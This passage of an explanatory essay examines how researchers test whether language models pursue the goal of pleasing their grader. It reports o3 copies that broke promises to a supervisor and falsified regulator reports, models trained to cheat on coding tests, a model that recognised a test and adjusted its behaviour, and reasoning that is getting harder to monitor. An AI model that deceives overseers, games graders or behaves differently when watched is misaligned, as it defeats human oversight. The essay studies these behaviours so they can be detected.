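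The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Another language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of each version on the first set and another copy on the second. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models respond to them, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

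Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

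The late version usually did what it had learned the grader wanted, whichever way the preferences were assigned. The result was similar in a second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and measured the difference between the two copies as

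Δ = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

where *p*₁ is how often a style appears when the grader prefers it and *p*₂ how often it appears when the other party does. This scale gives proper weight to changes near 0 or 100 percent. (On the same scale, the gap in promise-breaking grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.) Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training, while gaps between the other parties changed much less. On two of the sets that the paper examines most closely, the evidence for growth was mixed.

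Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code in the style users were said to prefer. This source of error doesn't arise with *E. coli*, which can't change its behavior because it has noticed the experimenter. Describing only one party's preferences also failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the fictional law required, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply.

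As a check, the researchers trained three models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one of these, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2.

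This is close to Kenton and colleagues' counterfactual test, with the model learning from the documents what had changed. But training on documents alters the weights, so the researchers have to assume that it changed the intended beliefs and little else. The results about o3 also come from a single training run. And the test can't distinguish a model that pleases its grader as an end in itself from one that does so as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

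*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when a model deceives someone after receiving an objective, that objective is enough to explain the deception. According to the paper, no known experiment on deception has shown an objective to be the model's own. The experiment with o3 seems to come close, since the documents described what each party wanted but not which party to obey. The preference for the grader had to come from somewhere else, and it grew over the run, which suggests that it came from reinforcement learning. If being produced by training kept a goal from being the model's own, then no goal produced by natural selection would belong to an animal.

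### What it means to find no encoded goal

The bacterium reliably climbs gradients, although nobody has found any representation of the source inside it. A language model could similarly cheat out of habit, for example by always skipping the difficult tests of its code. Højmark and colleagues wouldn't call this reward-seeking, because they apply the term only to models that represent their grader and act on what they believe it rewards. The model might keep cheating even if its beliefs about the grader changed, and a search for an encoded goal might find nothing.

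Finding no encoded goal is therefore only weakly reassuring. Nobody knows the real proportions, but suppose for illustration that 100 of 1,000 agents would reliably bring about some harmful outcome, and that half of these encode it as a goal. A search that detects 80 percent of encoded goals, with no false alarms, would identify 40 agents and leave 60 harmful ones among the other 960. An agent that passed the search would still have about a 6 percent chance of being harmful, down from 10 percent. If all 100 harmful agents encoded the outcome as a goal, the same search would lower that chance to about 2 percent.

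Good behavior is also limited evidence of a model's goal. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Someone who tested only that copy might have concluded that its goal was to be honest, just as someone who saw *E. coli* only in gradients of nutritious chemicals might have concluded that its goal was food.

All four kinds of test can find a goal that isn't there and miss one that is.

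| What the test looks for | How it can wrongly find a goal | How it can miss a goal or find the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches an outcome despite obstacles | It repeats one output out of habit | It lacks the ability to succeed, or behaves differently because it recognizes the test |
| A goal predicts the agent's choices | The observer allows goals that fit any text | The observer never tries the right goal, or two goals predict the same choices |
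| The agent changes course when its actions have different effects | It follows a hint in the prompt | It doesn't notice or believe the change, or the change doesn't affect its real goal |
| An internal state stands for the outcome and guides actions | A probe reads information that the agent doesn't use | The goal has a form that the probe can't read |

Combining the tests helps most when their errors have different causes. If an agent hides a goal because it recognizes a test, the goal might still be detectable in its activations. But the search for a representation and the test of changed beliefs could both miss a habit with no encoded goal, so an observer would also have to watch for the harmful outcome.

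Biologists can predict how *E. coli* would respond to an undetectable poison because they know its signaling pathway. Nobody understands a large language model that well, and such understanding is no longer the main aim of two leading research teams. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks' mechanisms and now favors work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

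Internal evidence is increasingly necessary because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

One newer method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without writing this in its output. The method also helped automated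 investigators examine a deliberately misaligned model. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that monitor activations directly.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. So that model does use the representation, which no one has shown for the map in GPT-OSS-20B. But a model could keep track of its grader without having the goal of pleasing it. A better test would edit only the model's representation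 of what the grader rewards. If the model then pursued the new target in many different tasks, it would be much more likely to have the goal of pleasing the grader.
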